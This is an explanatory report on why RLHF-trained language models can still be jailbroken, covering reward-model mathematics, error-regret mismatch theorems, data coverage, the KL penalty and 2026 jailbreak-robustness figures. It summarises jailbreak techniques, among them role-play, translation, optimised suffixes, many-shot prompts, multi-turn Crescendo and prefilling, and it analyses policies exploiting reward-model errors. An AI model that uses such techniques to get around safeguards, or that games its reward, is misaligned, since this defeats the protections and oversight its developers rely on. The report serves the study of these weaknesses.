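# Can errors in learned reward functions explain why RLHF-trained language models are still jailbroken?

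## What is a jailbreak, and how does RLHF teach a model to refuse?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shapes a language model's behaviour after the model has learned to predict text. People compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict which response they prefer, and the developers then adjust the language model until its responses score well on that second network. Most chat assistants learned to be polite and to refuse some requests through RLHF or a method derived from it. An assistant will usually refuse if someone asks outright how to break into a stranger's email account, but it sometimes gives instructions when the same request is put in a different form. A prompt that gets around a refusal in this way is called a jailbreak.

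Researchers disagree about why jailbreaks still work after RLHF training. One explanation, from the theory of reward learning, is that the network that predicts human preferences can be accurate on the data its developers tested it on but still push the language model toward the wrong behavior on other inputs. In rival explanations, the reward is not at fault. These explanations differ in their mechanics, so it helps to follow one harmful request, the one about the email account, through all of training.

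### From raw text to a reward model

A language model begins as a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model has no rule about harmful requests, so it responds to the email request with a plausible continuation, which may be a set of instructions, a scolding from a forum moderator, or more questions of the same kind.

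The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses to a range of prompts and the model learns to imitate them. For the email request, a good response might decline and offer to help the user recover their own account. The usual reference for the whole pipeline is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations, then had labelers compare the models' outputs on a larger set of prompts and used those preferences as the reward signal.

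The model produced by supervised fine-tuning is called the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each prompt $x$ a probability distribution over responses $y$. The reference policy's probability of responding to $x$ with $y$ is written $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$.

Now a labeler sees the email request with two responses under it, one with working instructions and one that declines, and marks the second as better. A mark of this kind is only a choice between two things, and reinforcement learning needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for turning paired comparisons into a ranking. It supposes that every response has a real-valued reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a labeler preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends on the gap between their rewards:

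$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, half the labelers prefer each one. If the rewards differ by 2, about 88% prefer the response with the higher reward, and if they differ by 4, about 98% do.

The reward model supplies the $r$ in this formula. It is typically a language model modified so that its last layer outputs a single number. Developers train it to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all the comparisons. After enough comparisons like the one above, it scores refusing the email request higher than complying.

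Two features of this fit bear on jailbreaks. The formula fixes only differences between responses to the same prompt. Add 10 to the reward of every response to the email request and no predicted preference changes, so the absolute level of a score means nothing, and a comparison of scores across prompts means very little. The loss is also an average over the comparisons that the developers happened to collect. If a strange kind of prompt makes up one comparison in a million, the reward model can score it absurdly and the average will hardly move. (How much damage such a gap in coverage can do to the policy is the central question of the theory.)

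### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

With the reward model fixed, the developers train the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy $\pi$ generates to prompts drawn from a set $D$. The second is the KL penalty, and its weight $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is penalized for departing from the reference policy. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. Developers include the penalty because the reward model was trained on ordinary responses, and without it the policy could learn to produce gibberish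 that happens to score well.

This objective has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The best policy takes the reference policy, multiplies the probability of each response by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Rearranged, the definition of $\pi^*$ reads $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Put that in place of $r$ in the objective for a single prompt, and the reference policy cancels, leaving

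$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

For example, suppose the reference policy complies with the email request half the time and refuses half the time, and the reward model scores every refusal exactly 2 points higher than every compliant response. Under the formula, training multiplies the odds of compliance by $e^{-2/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.5$ the model complies 1.8% of the time, and at $\beta = 0.2$ it complies about once in 22,000 tries. If the reward model scored both kinds of response equally, the model would still comply half the time after training. If it scored compliance 1 point higher, compliance would rise to 88% at $\beta = 0.5$.

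In this picture, RLHF teaches a model to refuse by shifting probability toward refusals. The size of the shift depends on the reward gap, $\beta$ and the reference policy's probabilities. The shift never reduces a response's probability to zero if the reference policy gave it a nonzero probability.

Many developers skip the separate reward model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, gives the motive: a reward model is hard to train well, and a bad one can greatly affect the policy that learns from it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, uses the rearranged formula above, in which the reward appears as $\beta$ times a log-ratio of two policies plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only differences between rewards, so the prompt-only term drops out, and the developers can fit the language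 model directly to the labelers' choices by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. Its implicit reward is the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which anyone with access to both models can compute. DPO removes the reinforcement learning, and it did as well as the older methods or better in the original paper's tests. Reward errors are still a concern, since the policy itself now encodes the reward. The paper left open how a DPO policy generalises beyond its training distribution compared with a policy that learned from an explicit reward model, which is the question that matters most for jailbreaks.

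### What counts as a jailbreak

To call an attack a jailbreak, we need to observe the model refusing a request made directly and giving a harmful response when the request is disguised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly defines jailbreaks as adversarial prompts meant to get around refusal training and obtain harmful help. A base model that answers the email request with instructions hasn't been jailbroken, because there was no refusal to get around. The same is true of a model whose developers never included such requests in their safety training. That model is unsafe, but the attacker needed no skill.

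Jailbreaks are odd because the model refuses the direct prompt but answers the disguised one, although a reader can see that both ask for the same thing. The refusal is evidence that the training worked, at least for the direct prompt. The useful answer is evidence that the model still has the knowledge and has inferred what the user wants.

Attackers disguise their requests in several ways. *Explained* (Kumari, 2026), a newspaper guide to the subject, describes role-play, in which the user casts the model as a character or an expert exempt from the usual limits. It also describes hiding the intent through coded language, odd spellings or translation. Translation works best into languages that are rare in the safety data. Some attackers use a computer to search for a string of characters, often meaningless to a human reader, that makes the model comply when added after the request. Others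 fill the prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying. Some spread the request over several turns, starting with harmless questions. Microsoft researchers named one such method Crescendo, and Kumari reports that, according to the company, it could work in fewer than ten exchanges.

A single success can be luck, so security researchers look for universal jailbreaks, a much stricter standard than eliciting one toxic sentence. Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, describes them in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) as methods that keep yielding accurate harmful information through the many exchanges a real harmful project would take.

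### How robust the models of 2026 are

The leading models have handled direct prompts almost perfectly for some time. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 gave a harmless response to 98.76% of clearly violating single-turn requests. It again described high rates for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, with few needless refusals of benign requests.

Disguised prompts are harder for models to refuse. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its flagship GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful response, therefore fell from about 41% to 8.5%. This improvement is large, but there are two reasons to discount it. First, according to OpenAI's system card, attacker models wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak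 tests specifically to break GPT models, so older models were bound to do badly on them. If OpenAI built the cybersecurity set in the same way, part of the gap comes from the choice of prompts. Second, attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, ten of them at 8.5% each would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but OpenAI does account for repeated attempts in its multi-turn tests, where the attacker adapts to the model's answers. In these tests, the model passes at a budget of $n$ attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in all $n$. Astra also did better than its predecessors on these tests, against attackers quite unlike the ones OpenAI used in training.

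Resistance to jailbreaks has not improved steadily. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that in early tests its two models resisted attempts to get around their rules less well than GPT-6 Astra had. The system card, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), confirms the regression and says that OpenAI responded by adjusting the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests.

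In the Astra card, OpenAI ran all of its jailbreak tests on the model alone. Users interact with a system that also includes classifiers, which are separate programs that screen prompts and responses and can block either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two products as one model with different levels of safeguards, with Fable available to everyone and Mythos to approved users. If an attack failed on Fable but worked on Mythos, that would be evidence about the safeguards, not about the reward that shaped the model.

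Independent tests mostly measure the system. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automatically assembled attack prompts against four systems. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

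| System | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; over $14,000 if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains, $24 for cybersecurity alone |

FAR.AI calls these figures optimistic, since they assume an attacker with little skill. For some models, expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold.

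About two in five of OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol on its own, while none of FAR.AI's attacks succeeded against the model with its safeguards. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different attacks and measures of success, but it suggests that much of a system's security can come from outside the model. Model-only figures are therefore better evidence for testing a theory about reward learning, since safeguards can stop nearly all attacks even when the policy has every fault the theory predicts.

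AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports that testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined, but that the expert effort needed for a jailbreak rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies puts the increase at ten minutes to seven hours. He also reports that jailbreaks took five hours for requests about biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, and that models with openly published weights are 15 times easier to break. Both gaps make sense if safeguards are strongest where developers have put the most effort: biology has had a great deal of attention, and nobody can make people run a classifier with weights that anyone can download. Scores on capability benchmarks account for only about a tenth of the variation in jailbreak resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$), so there is little reason to expect the problem to fade as models become more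 capable.

None of these numbers measures how much harm a jailbreak would allow. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a draft scale intended to measure this. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026), the scale scores a jailbreak on how easily people can find and use it, the range of tasks it enables and, above all, what it adds to the tools an attacker already has.

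### How training has changed since 2022

Leading developers now use methods descended from the InstructGPT recipe. One change came in 2022, when Anthropic described constitutional AI, in which a language model replaces human judges on questions of harm and compares responses against a written list of principles. Written rules remain central at Anthropic, which measures adherence to its constitution in the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic reports that the model improved on the previous Sonnet in that measure and in resistance to misuse, but did slightly worse against harmful system prompts and against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer.

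OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, and teaches it to its models through a large and varied set of worked cases. The models also learn by reinforcement to write out a long chain of thought before they answer, which OpenAI says lets them apply specific policies and better resist attempts to get round the rules. The developers hope the models will come closer to judging what the user wants, instead of refusing certain prompts by reflex. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company has also trained Astra to move its refusal boundary, so that it responds more cautiously to users the company has flagged as a possible high risk. Automated attackers now also write jailbreaks for the model to train on, so the training set includes at least some disguised prompts.

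It is unclear how far the mathematics of RLHF still applies. The formula for the optimal policy holds for any reward with a KL penalty, whatever the reward's source, so an AI judge's mistakes can do the same damage as errors in a model of human preferences. The response in that formula now includes the reasoning before the answer. But developers rarely publish their exact objective, and a result about Bradley-Terry rewards may not apply to a model trained on graded answers and a rulebook.

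These changes don't resolve the basic puzzle. If someone disguises the email request and the model complies, the fault could lie in the reward that the developers' network learned, in how they trained the policy on it, or in what the policy does on prompts it never saw. If the reward gap between refusing and complying shrank to zero on the disguised prompt, even a perfect optimiser would have left the reference policy's balance between the two unchanged. If the gap was still 2 points, the formula predicts a refusal almost every time, so the model has fallen short of the optimum, perhaps because training stopped too soon or never included a prompt of that kind.

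## Can a reward model be accurate on its data and still produce a bad policy?

Developers test a reward model on fresh comparisons before they train a policy with it, but this test can miss errors that lead to a bad policy. A reward model can agree with the intended ranking in 999 of every 1,000 comparisons between refusing the email request and complying with it, and the policy that scores best on it can still comply every time.

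In most of machine learning, a good result on held-out data is strong evidence that a model will do well on new data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025), a survey of how to learn policies from data collected in advance, starts from the standard guarantee for a classifier: its error rate on $n$ held-out examples is within $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/2n}$ of its true error rate, with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 10,000 examples, that is 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. But the guarantee only covers new inputs from the same distribution as the test examples. A program that recognises cats has no influence over which photographs people give it, whereas a policy picks the responses that the reward model will score, and training keeps changing which ones it picks.

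As early as 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* identified the need for reward models that stay accurate in situations the agent has never visited. It illustrated this need with an experiment on Atari games, in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The reward model's score for the agent kept rising while the agent's actual game score collapsed.

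### One request and 1,001 responses

As a small example, suppose a policy receives one harmful request and can either refuse or give the harmful answer in one of 1,000 styles, such as in English, in Welsh, as a poem, or with a cat emoji in place of every space. The developers want a refusal to receive a reward of 1 and a harmful answer to receive 0, whatever its style. Half of the responses in the training data are refusals, and the other half are harmful answers spread evenly over the styles. The reward model scores every response correctly except harmful answers in one style.

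| Response | True reward | Probability in the data | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each of 999 harmful styles | 0 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| The remaining harmful style | 0 | 0.0005 | 2 |

The expected error is the average gap between the learned and the true reward over the data. Only one row contributes, so the expected error is $0.0005 \times 2 = 0.001$. The policy that maximises the learned reward always answers in the misjudged style, because that style has the highest learned reward, 2. This policy earns a true reward of 0, when it could have earned 1.

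A developer would struggle to notice the error. If the test pairs the refusal with harmful answers drawn from the data, the reward model ranks 99.9% of the pairs correctly. A test set of 1,000 such pairs has a 37% chance of containing no examples of the bad style, in which case the reward model would get a perfect score. Real reward models are much less accurate. *R-Align* (2026) reports accuracies between 65% and 88% on three benchmarks for Qwen3-14B, an open language model used as a judge.

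The size of the error is also a poor guide to how harmful the policy will be, because a policy that maximises reward depends only on which response scores highest. Suppose a second reward model scores all 1,000 harmful styles at 0.9 and the refusal at 1. Its expected error is 0.45, 450 times that of the first model, yet the policy that maximises it always refuses.

### Regret and safe data

Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues proved a set of theorems about this worry in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (ICML 2025), which they also summarised on LessWrong. They study agents that take many actions in sequence. A chatbot that answers one prompt is the one-step case, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action.

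Write $R$ for the true reward, $\hat R$ for the reward model and $J_R(\pi)$ for the average true reward that a policy $\pi$ earns. The regret of the policy is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_R(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi'} J_R(\pi') - J_R(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} J_R(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} J_R(\pi')}.$$

Regret runs from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. In the example, the best policy earns a reward of 1, while the worst policy and the trained policy both earn 0, so the trained policy's regret is 1.

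Now fix two numbers: $\varepsilon$, the largest expected error that the developers will accept in a reward model, and $L$, the level of regret that they want to stay below. A data distribution $D$ is safe if every reward model with

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat R(x,y) - R(x,y)|}{\mathrm{range}\,R}\right] \le \varepsilon$$

gives a policy with regret below $L$ once someone optimises the policy fully against it. (Dividing by the range of $R$, its highest value minus its lowest, makes the units irrelevant.) If even one reward model passes the error test and leads to a policy with regret of $L$ or more, the distribution is unsafe. Fluri and colleagues call the combination of low error and high regret error-regret mismatch. The data in the example are unsafe at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ for every $L$ up to 1, and the table shows the reward model that proves it.

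Developers don't measure this error directly, because labelers give comparisons and nobody observes $R$. Fluri and colleagues show that, for many common training objectives, a small expected error implies a small training loss. A reward model that passes the error test above but still produces a bad policy would therefore also have a small loss under those objectives.

### How small the error has to be

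The first result is that if $D$ gives every possible response to every prompt a positive probability, then for any $L$ above 0, a small enough $\varepsilon$ makes $D$ safe. As the permitted error $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the reward model must match the true reward more closely everywhere, and eventually the two have the same best policies.

For a single prompt the proof takes a few lines. Let $y^*$ be the truly best response and $\hat y$ the response that the reward model scores highest, so that $\hat R(\hat y) \ge \hat R(y^*)$. Then

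$$R(y^*) - R(\hat y) \;\le\; |R(y^*) - \hat R(y^*)| + |\hat R(\hat y) - R(\hat y)|.$$

$\hat y$ can get the higher learned reward only if the errors on these two responses add up to at least the true gap between them. The expected error weights each of these errors by at least $D_{\min}$, the probability of the least likely response in the data. Their sum is therefore at most $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{range}\,R / D_{\min}$, and the regret is at most $\varepsilon / D_{\min}$, so any $\varepsilon$ below $L \cdot D_{\min}$ is safe.

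The general bound has the same form. Fluri and colleagues prove that $D$ is safe whenever

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{range}\,J_R}{\mathrm{range}\,R}\cdot \min_{(x,y)} D(x,y)\cdot L,$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With a single request, everything in front of the minimum comes to $1/\sqrt2$. For the 1,000 styles and $L = 1$ the bound then gives 0.00035, while the exact threshold is 0.0005. The gap is a factor of $\sqrt2$, which is also how far Fluri and colleagues say the bound can be from the best possible one.

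An error of 0.0005 is achievable when there are only 1,001 responses. If someone could grade responses by their true reward, about 6,000 random draws from the data would reveal a single wrong style 95% of the time. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{94}$ possible responses of just 20 tokens. The least likely of them can have a probability of at most one in $10^{94}$, so the guarantee applies only if the expected error is below that. The guarantee is true but useless for a chatbot, because no test could detect an error that small and no training could remove it.

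### Why better data may not help

Developers can't make $\varepsilon$ extremely small. They stop when the reward model is about as good as they can make it, so they need to know which data would be safe at that level of error. According to the theorem, the data are unsafe if some policy has regret of at least $L$ and the data give a total probability below $\varepsilon$ to all the responses that this policy ever produces (its support).

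The proof uses the example's bad policy, "always answer in the misjudged style". A reward model can equal the true reward everywhere outside that policy's support and give the highest true reward, 1, inside it. No policy then scores higher than the bad one, so it is optimal, at worst tied with refusing. The reward model is wrong only on the support, by no more than the full range of the reward, so its expected error is at most the probability of the support, here 0.0005. Scoring the style slightly above 1 breaks the tie and adds almost nothing to the expected error, so the score of 2 in the table was higher than necessary. The argument also works for multiple styles or requests. If a developer collects data on 500 harmful requests and the same style makes up 0.0005 of the data overall, a reward model can misjudge it on all 500 with the same small error.

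Collecting more harmful answers in rare styles can't raise all 1,000 styles above a probability of $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, because probabilities add up to 1. At most 100 styles can have a probability of 0.01 or more, which leaves at least 900 below it. The corollary generalizes this to any set of at least $1/\varepsilon$ policies where each has regret of at least $L$ and no two ever produce the same response. At least one of these policies has a support with probability of at most $\varepsilon$, so every possible data distribution is unsafe. With 1,000 styles, this happens for every $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 or more.

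In the example, even the best possible data would only about double the tolerable error. A reward model can rank the harmful answer highest either by raising the reward of a style or by lowering the reward of the refusal, and changing the less probable of the two adds less error. The data are therefore safe exactly when all 1,001 responses have a probability above $\varepsilon$. The best choice is to spread the data evenly, at 1/1,001 each, which raises the tolerable error from 0.0005 to just under 0.001.

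Fluri and colleagues found that, for a policy that simply maximises the learned reward, a data distribution is safe if and only if it satisfies a particular list of linear inequalities. Any mixture of two safe distributions is therefore also safe. However, the inequalities depend on the true reward and the full set of bad policies, and a developer who knew those would not need a reward model.

How often do the conditions of the corollary hold? Fluri and colleagues think they are fairly common for chatbots, since one can assign a policy to each answer style and there are a great many styles. The arithmetic supports them. Twenty independent yes-or-no choices about formatting already give more than a million styles, enough to make every data distribution unsafe at an error of one in a million. (The paper also has versions of these results for training with a KL penalty, and it offers them as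 a possible explanation for jailbreaks.)

### The worst case and the likely case

These are all worst-case results. Data counts as unsafe if even one of the functions that pass the error test is a bad reward model. The theorems don't give the probability that training would find such a model. Fluri and colleagues treat training as a black box, and they expect deep learning to do better than the worst case here, as it often does elsewhere. They write that it is still to be determined how far the failures they analyse explain errors in practice.

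The example of the 1,000 styles gives some idea of when ordinary training would go wrong. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 1 means that labelers prefer the refusal to a harmful answer 73% of the time. Suppose the developers compare each style with the refusal ten times, for 10,000 labels in total, and the reward model treats every style as a separate case. By chance, about 28 styles will get mostly wrong labels, and the reward model will rank them above the refusal. Just one such error is enough to make the optimal policy give a harmful answer. With 100 comparisons per style, or 100,000 labels, the chance that even one style ranks level with the refusal or above it falls below 1%. In practice, however, most of the styles a language model can produce will never get even one label.

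Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that standard reward fitting can produce a bad policy however many comparisons there are. Their example has four responses, A, B, C and D, with true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1, so D is the best choice. The reward model is built so that C always scores 0 and A's score always equals B's plus D's. Of $n$ comparisons, all but one are between A and B. The model learns the difference between their scores accurately from these, and that difference is D's score. The one remaining comparison, between B and C, is the only evidence of whether B's score should be positive or negative. About 27% of the time, the labeler picks B. The fitted score of B is then positive, so A or B gets the highest score, and the policy loses at least one point of reward compared with choosing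 D.

Adding comparisons between A and B does not fix this. Zhu and colleagues give a conservative lower bound of 0.1 on the average loss for every $n$ above 1. The example is contrived, since the share of data on the comparison that matters shrinks as $n$ grows, and a fixed share of even 1% would eventually fix the problem. But it partly answers the objection to worst-case reasoning, because the usual method picks the bad reward model with a known and substantial probability.

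Two things could make real training safer than these examples. First, neural networks generalise across styles. If a reward model has learned from English, French and Spanish that instructions for breaking into an account deserve a low score, it will probably give a low score to the same instructions in Portuguese, even with no Portuguese training data. The theorems allow a reward model that is right about 999 styles and wildly wrong about one, but such a function may be very hard for a network to learn by accident. Generalisation doesn't always help, though, because it could also spread a mistake from one style to similar ones. Second, the theorems assume a fully optimised policy, but reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the policy generates during training. If the policy never writes with cat emojis, training can't reinforce their use, even if the reward model would give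 them a high score.

### What coverage has to mean

The research that Jiang and Xie survey measures the weakness in all these examples with a policy's coverage coefficient, which compares how often the policy makes each choice with how often that choice occurs in the data. If there is only one situation and the policy always makes the same choice, the coefficient is one divided by that choice's probability in the data. In the example with 1,000 styles, the policy that always refuses has a coefficient of 2, and each policy that always uses one harmful style has a coefficient of 2,000.

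If the developers pick the policy with the highest estimated reward, the guarantee on its performance depends on the worst coefficient among all the policies they might have picked. Jiang and Xie call this requirement all-policy coverage. It calls for good data even about terrible policies, because the developers need to know that a policy is terrible to rule it out. The survey also includes a result similar to Fluri and colleagues' corollary. If an agent moves through a tree by choosing one of $k$ branches at each of $H$ steps, and each path is a separate policy, then some policy has a coefficient of at least $k^H$, whatever data anyone collects. Text has this tree structure, with each branch corresponding to a token.

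Pessimism is the standard way to reduce how much the data must cover. Instead of picking the response with the highest estimated reward, the developers pick the one with the highest lower bound, which is the estimate minus a margin for uncertainty. A rare style that looks good based on ten labels gets a large deduction, while a refusal with thousands of labels gets almost none. The guarantee then depends only on how well the data cover the best policy, or any other good policy the developers are content to match. In the 1,000-styles example, this lowers the coefficient from 2,000 to 2. Because the guarantees scale with the square root of the coefficient, plain maximisation needs about 1,000 times as much data for the same assurance. Zhu and colleagues show that pessimism also fixes their four-response example by making the loss shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

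More recent work on language models and reward learning also finds that a policy's quality depends on both reward error and data coverage. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) describes methods that directly maximise a learned reward as prone to exploiting its errors unless the data cover all candidate policies well. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) bounds the regret of the maximising policy by the reward model's estimation error times a factor for coverage of all policies. Its bound for the pessimistic policy uses the same error, but the factor is for coverage of the best policy only. Its version of all-policy coverage depends on which reward functions the developers can fit. This is a formal counterpart to the point about neural networks, since a limited set of reward functions may be unable to single out one style. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies a KL-penalised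 objective and finds that regret depends on reward error and a coverage factor, which can be arbitrarily large even when the error is bounded.

It is easier to prove results about pessimism than to use it. Developers have to know how uncertain the reward model's score is for each response, and Zhu and colleagues concede that their algorithm may not be possible to implement directly when the reward model is a neural network. A margin for sampling error also does not help if the network gives wrong scores with high confidence to a kind of text it was never trained on.

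### Does accuracy predict the policy in practice?

Experiments on real reward models support a position between the theorems and the view that accuracy is enough. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured both the accuracy of reward models and the quality of the policies trained on them. Since nobody has access to the true human reward, they trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies of it. They optimised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against each one, using both best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, and full reinforcement learning with no KL penalty.

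Accuracy predicted policy quality, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-$n$ and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, where 1 would mean that accuracy ranked the policies perfectly. But reward models of similar accuracy led to policies with quite different regret. The correlation for reinforcement learning also weakened as the researchers reworded more of the prompts in the accuracy test, so that they no longer matched the prompts used to judge the policy. These results probably overstate how well accuracy predicts policy quality, because flipping labels at random spreads errors thinly over the data, while the theorems concern errors concentrated where the data are sparse.

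The example of the 1,000 styles suggests why accuracy should be a better guide for best-of-$n$ than for full optimisation. If the model writes 16 responses with the same probabilities as the data, the misjudged style is among them only 0.8% of the time. Even with 1,000 responses it appears just 39% of the time, whereas full optimisation always finds it. Wen and colleagues similarly suggest that best-of-$n$ is the more local and stable method. Consistent with this, scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, strongly predicted results in best-of-$n$ sampling. For RLHF, an important factor was whether the policy and the reward model came from the same family of models, which a score for the reward model alone cannot capture.

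*R-Align* gives the starkest example, comparing two training runs of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. One run used Qwen3-14B as the judge and the other used the larger RRM-32B, which had similar benchmark accuracy. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy kept improving on independent tests when trained under Qwen3-14B, but its performance collapsed across general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks when trained under RRM-32B. One pair of judges can't show how common this is, but it shows that error-regret mismatch can occur in a real training run with a judge whose accuracy would not have raised concern.

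*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that ranking accuracy is a flawed test of a reward model because it treats every misranked pair as equally harmful, when some mistakes are harmless and a few even help the policy learn. The paper adjusts the measure by weighting mistakes by their likely effect on training. Across three families of models, the adjusted measures usually correlated with the final policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes weak.

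## Does the KL penalty prevent the failure?

In the example with 1,000 styles, training had no KL penalty. Adding one lowers the training objective when the policy adopts a style that the reference policy almost never uses, so the penalty can cancel out small reward errors on rare responses. The formula for the optimal policy shows how large an error must be to outweigh the penalty.

### The size of error that beats the penalty

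Suppose the reference policy refuses the email request half the time, answers in one rare harmful style one time in a million, and gives other harmful answers the rest of the time. The true reward is still 1 for a refusal and 0 for any harmful answer, and the reward model is wrong only about the rare style. Let $\beta$ be 0.1.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, writes the optimal policy as a ratio between two outputs, so that the normalising constant cancels. For the rare harmful style $h$ and the refusal $s$, this gives

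$$\frac{\pi^*(h)}{\pi^*(s)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat R(h) - \hat R(s)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The first factor on the right is 0.000002, so the two responses are equally likely when the exponential equals 500,000. This takes a reward gap of $0.1 \times \ln 500{,}000 \approx 1.31$. The refusal scores 1, so the rare style has to score about 2.31. The policy changes quickly around that point, using the rare style 4% of the time at a score of 2.0 and about 99% at 2.8.

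If the training data come from the reference policy, the expected error at a score of 2.8 is $0.000001 \times 2.8 = 0.0000028$. Developers could collect 100,000 pairs of responses to this one request and still have an 82% chance of never seeing the style.

Solving the ratio for a tie gives a general rule for how much the reward model has to overestimate the harmful answer, if it scores the refusal correctly:

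$$\hat R(h) - R(h) = \big[R(s) - R(h)\big] + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h)}.$$

The term in brackets is the true gap between refusing and complying, which the error must exceed even without a penalty. The penalty adds only the second term. Each time the style becomes ten times rarer, the score it needs rises by only 0.23, while the error's weight in the data falls by a factor of ten.

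| Probability of the style under the reference policy | Score that ties with refusing | Expected error at that score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.62 | 0.0016 |
| 0.000001 | 2.31 | 0.0000023 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 3.69 | $3.7 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| $10^{-94}$ | 22.6 | $2.3 \times 10^{-93}$ |

A score of 22.6 would be a very large error for a reward model whose scores should fall between 0 and 1. The penalty therefore protects well against individual strings that are extremely unlikely, but poorly against styles that are only rare. A style usually includes many strings, and if they share the same error, the penalty depends on their combined probability.

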